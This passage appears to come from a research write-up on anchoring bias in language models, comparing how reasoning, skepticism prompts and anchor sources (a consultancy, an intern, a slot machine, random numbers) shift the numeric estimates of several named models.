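Without reasoning, the models treated a record of 64 observations as if it contained 17 to 30. With reasoning, they treated it as if it contained 58 to 67, which is close to correct. But when the prompt stated only a rate, without a number of observations, the reasoning models still treated it as worth 3 to 9 observations. Reasoning helped when the models had observations to count. A model can't work out how much weight to give a number without knowing what it is based on, and most anchors come without that information.

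When a quantity is invented, following the anchor may even be rational, because the model has no other basis for an answer. Skepticism does little to prevent it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, telling gpt-oss-120b that it was skeptical and independent-minded reduced the index only from 0.951 to 0.901.

The T-shirt experiment partly fits this explanation too. GPT-5.4 Mini followed McKinsey's price far more often than an intern's, which is reasonable if it was weighting each price by how much the source was likely to know. But a slot machine also shifted the models' probabilities about when Gandhi died, though it provides no evidence about the date. Qwen3-8B nearly copied anchors that Jhang had labelled as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Some anchoring in small models therefore can't be a reasonable use of evidence.

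Kraishan's scenarios are harder to classify. The 87% in the question about spending more than 87% of a budget is meant to be irrelevant, but a model might reasonably assume that the question uses this figure because it is plausible. Further thinking would not correct that assumption, because nothing in the scenario contradicts it. Telling the model that the 87% was drawn at random would show how much of the shift depends on the assumption. If thinking reduced the shift only in that version, the model had probably been treating the number as a suggestion in the original.
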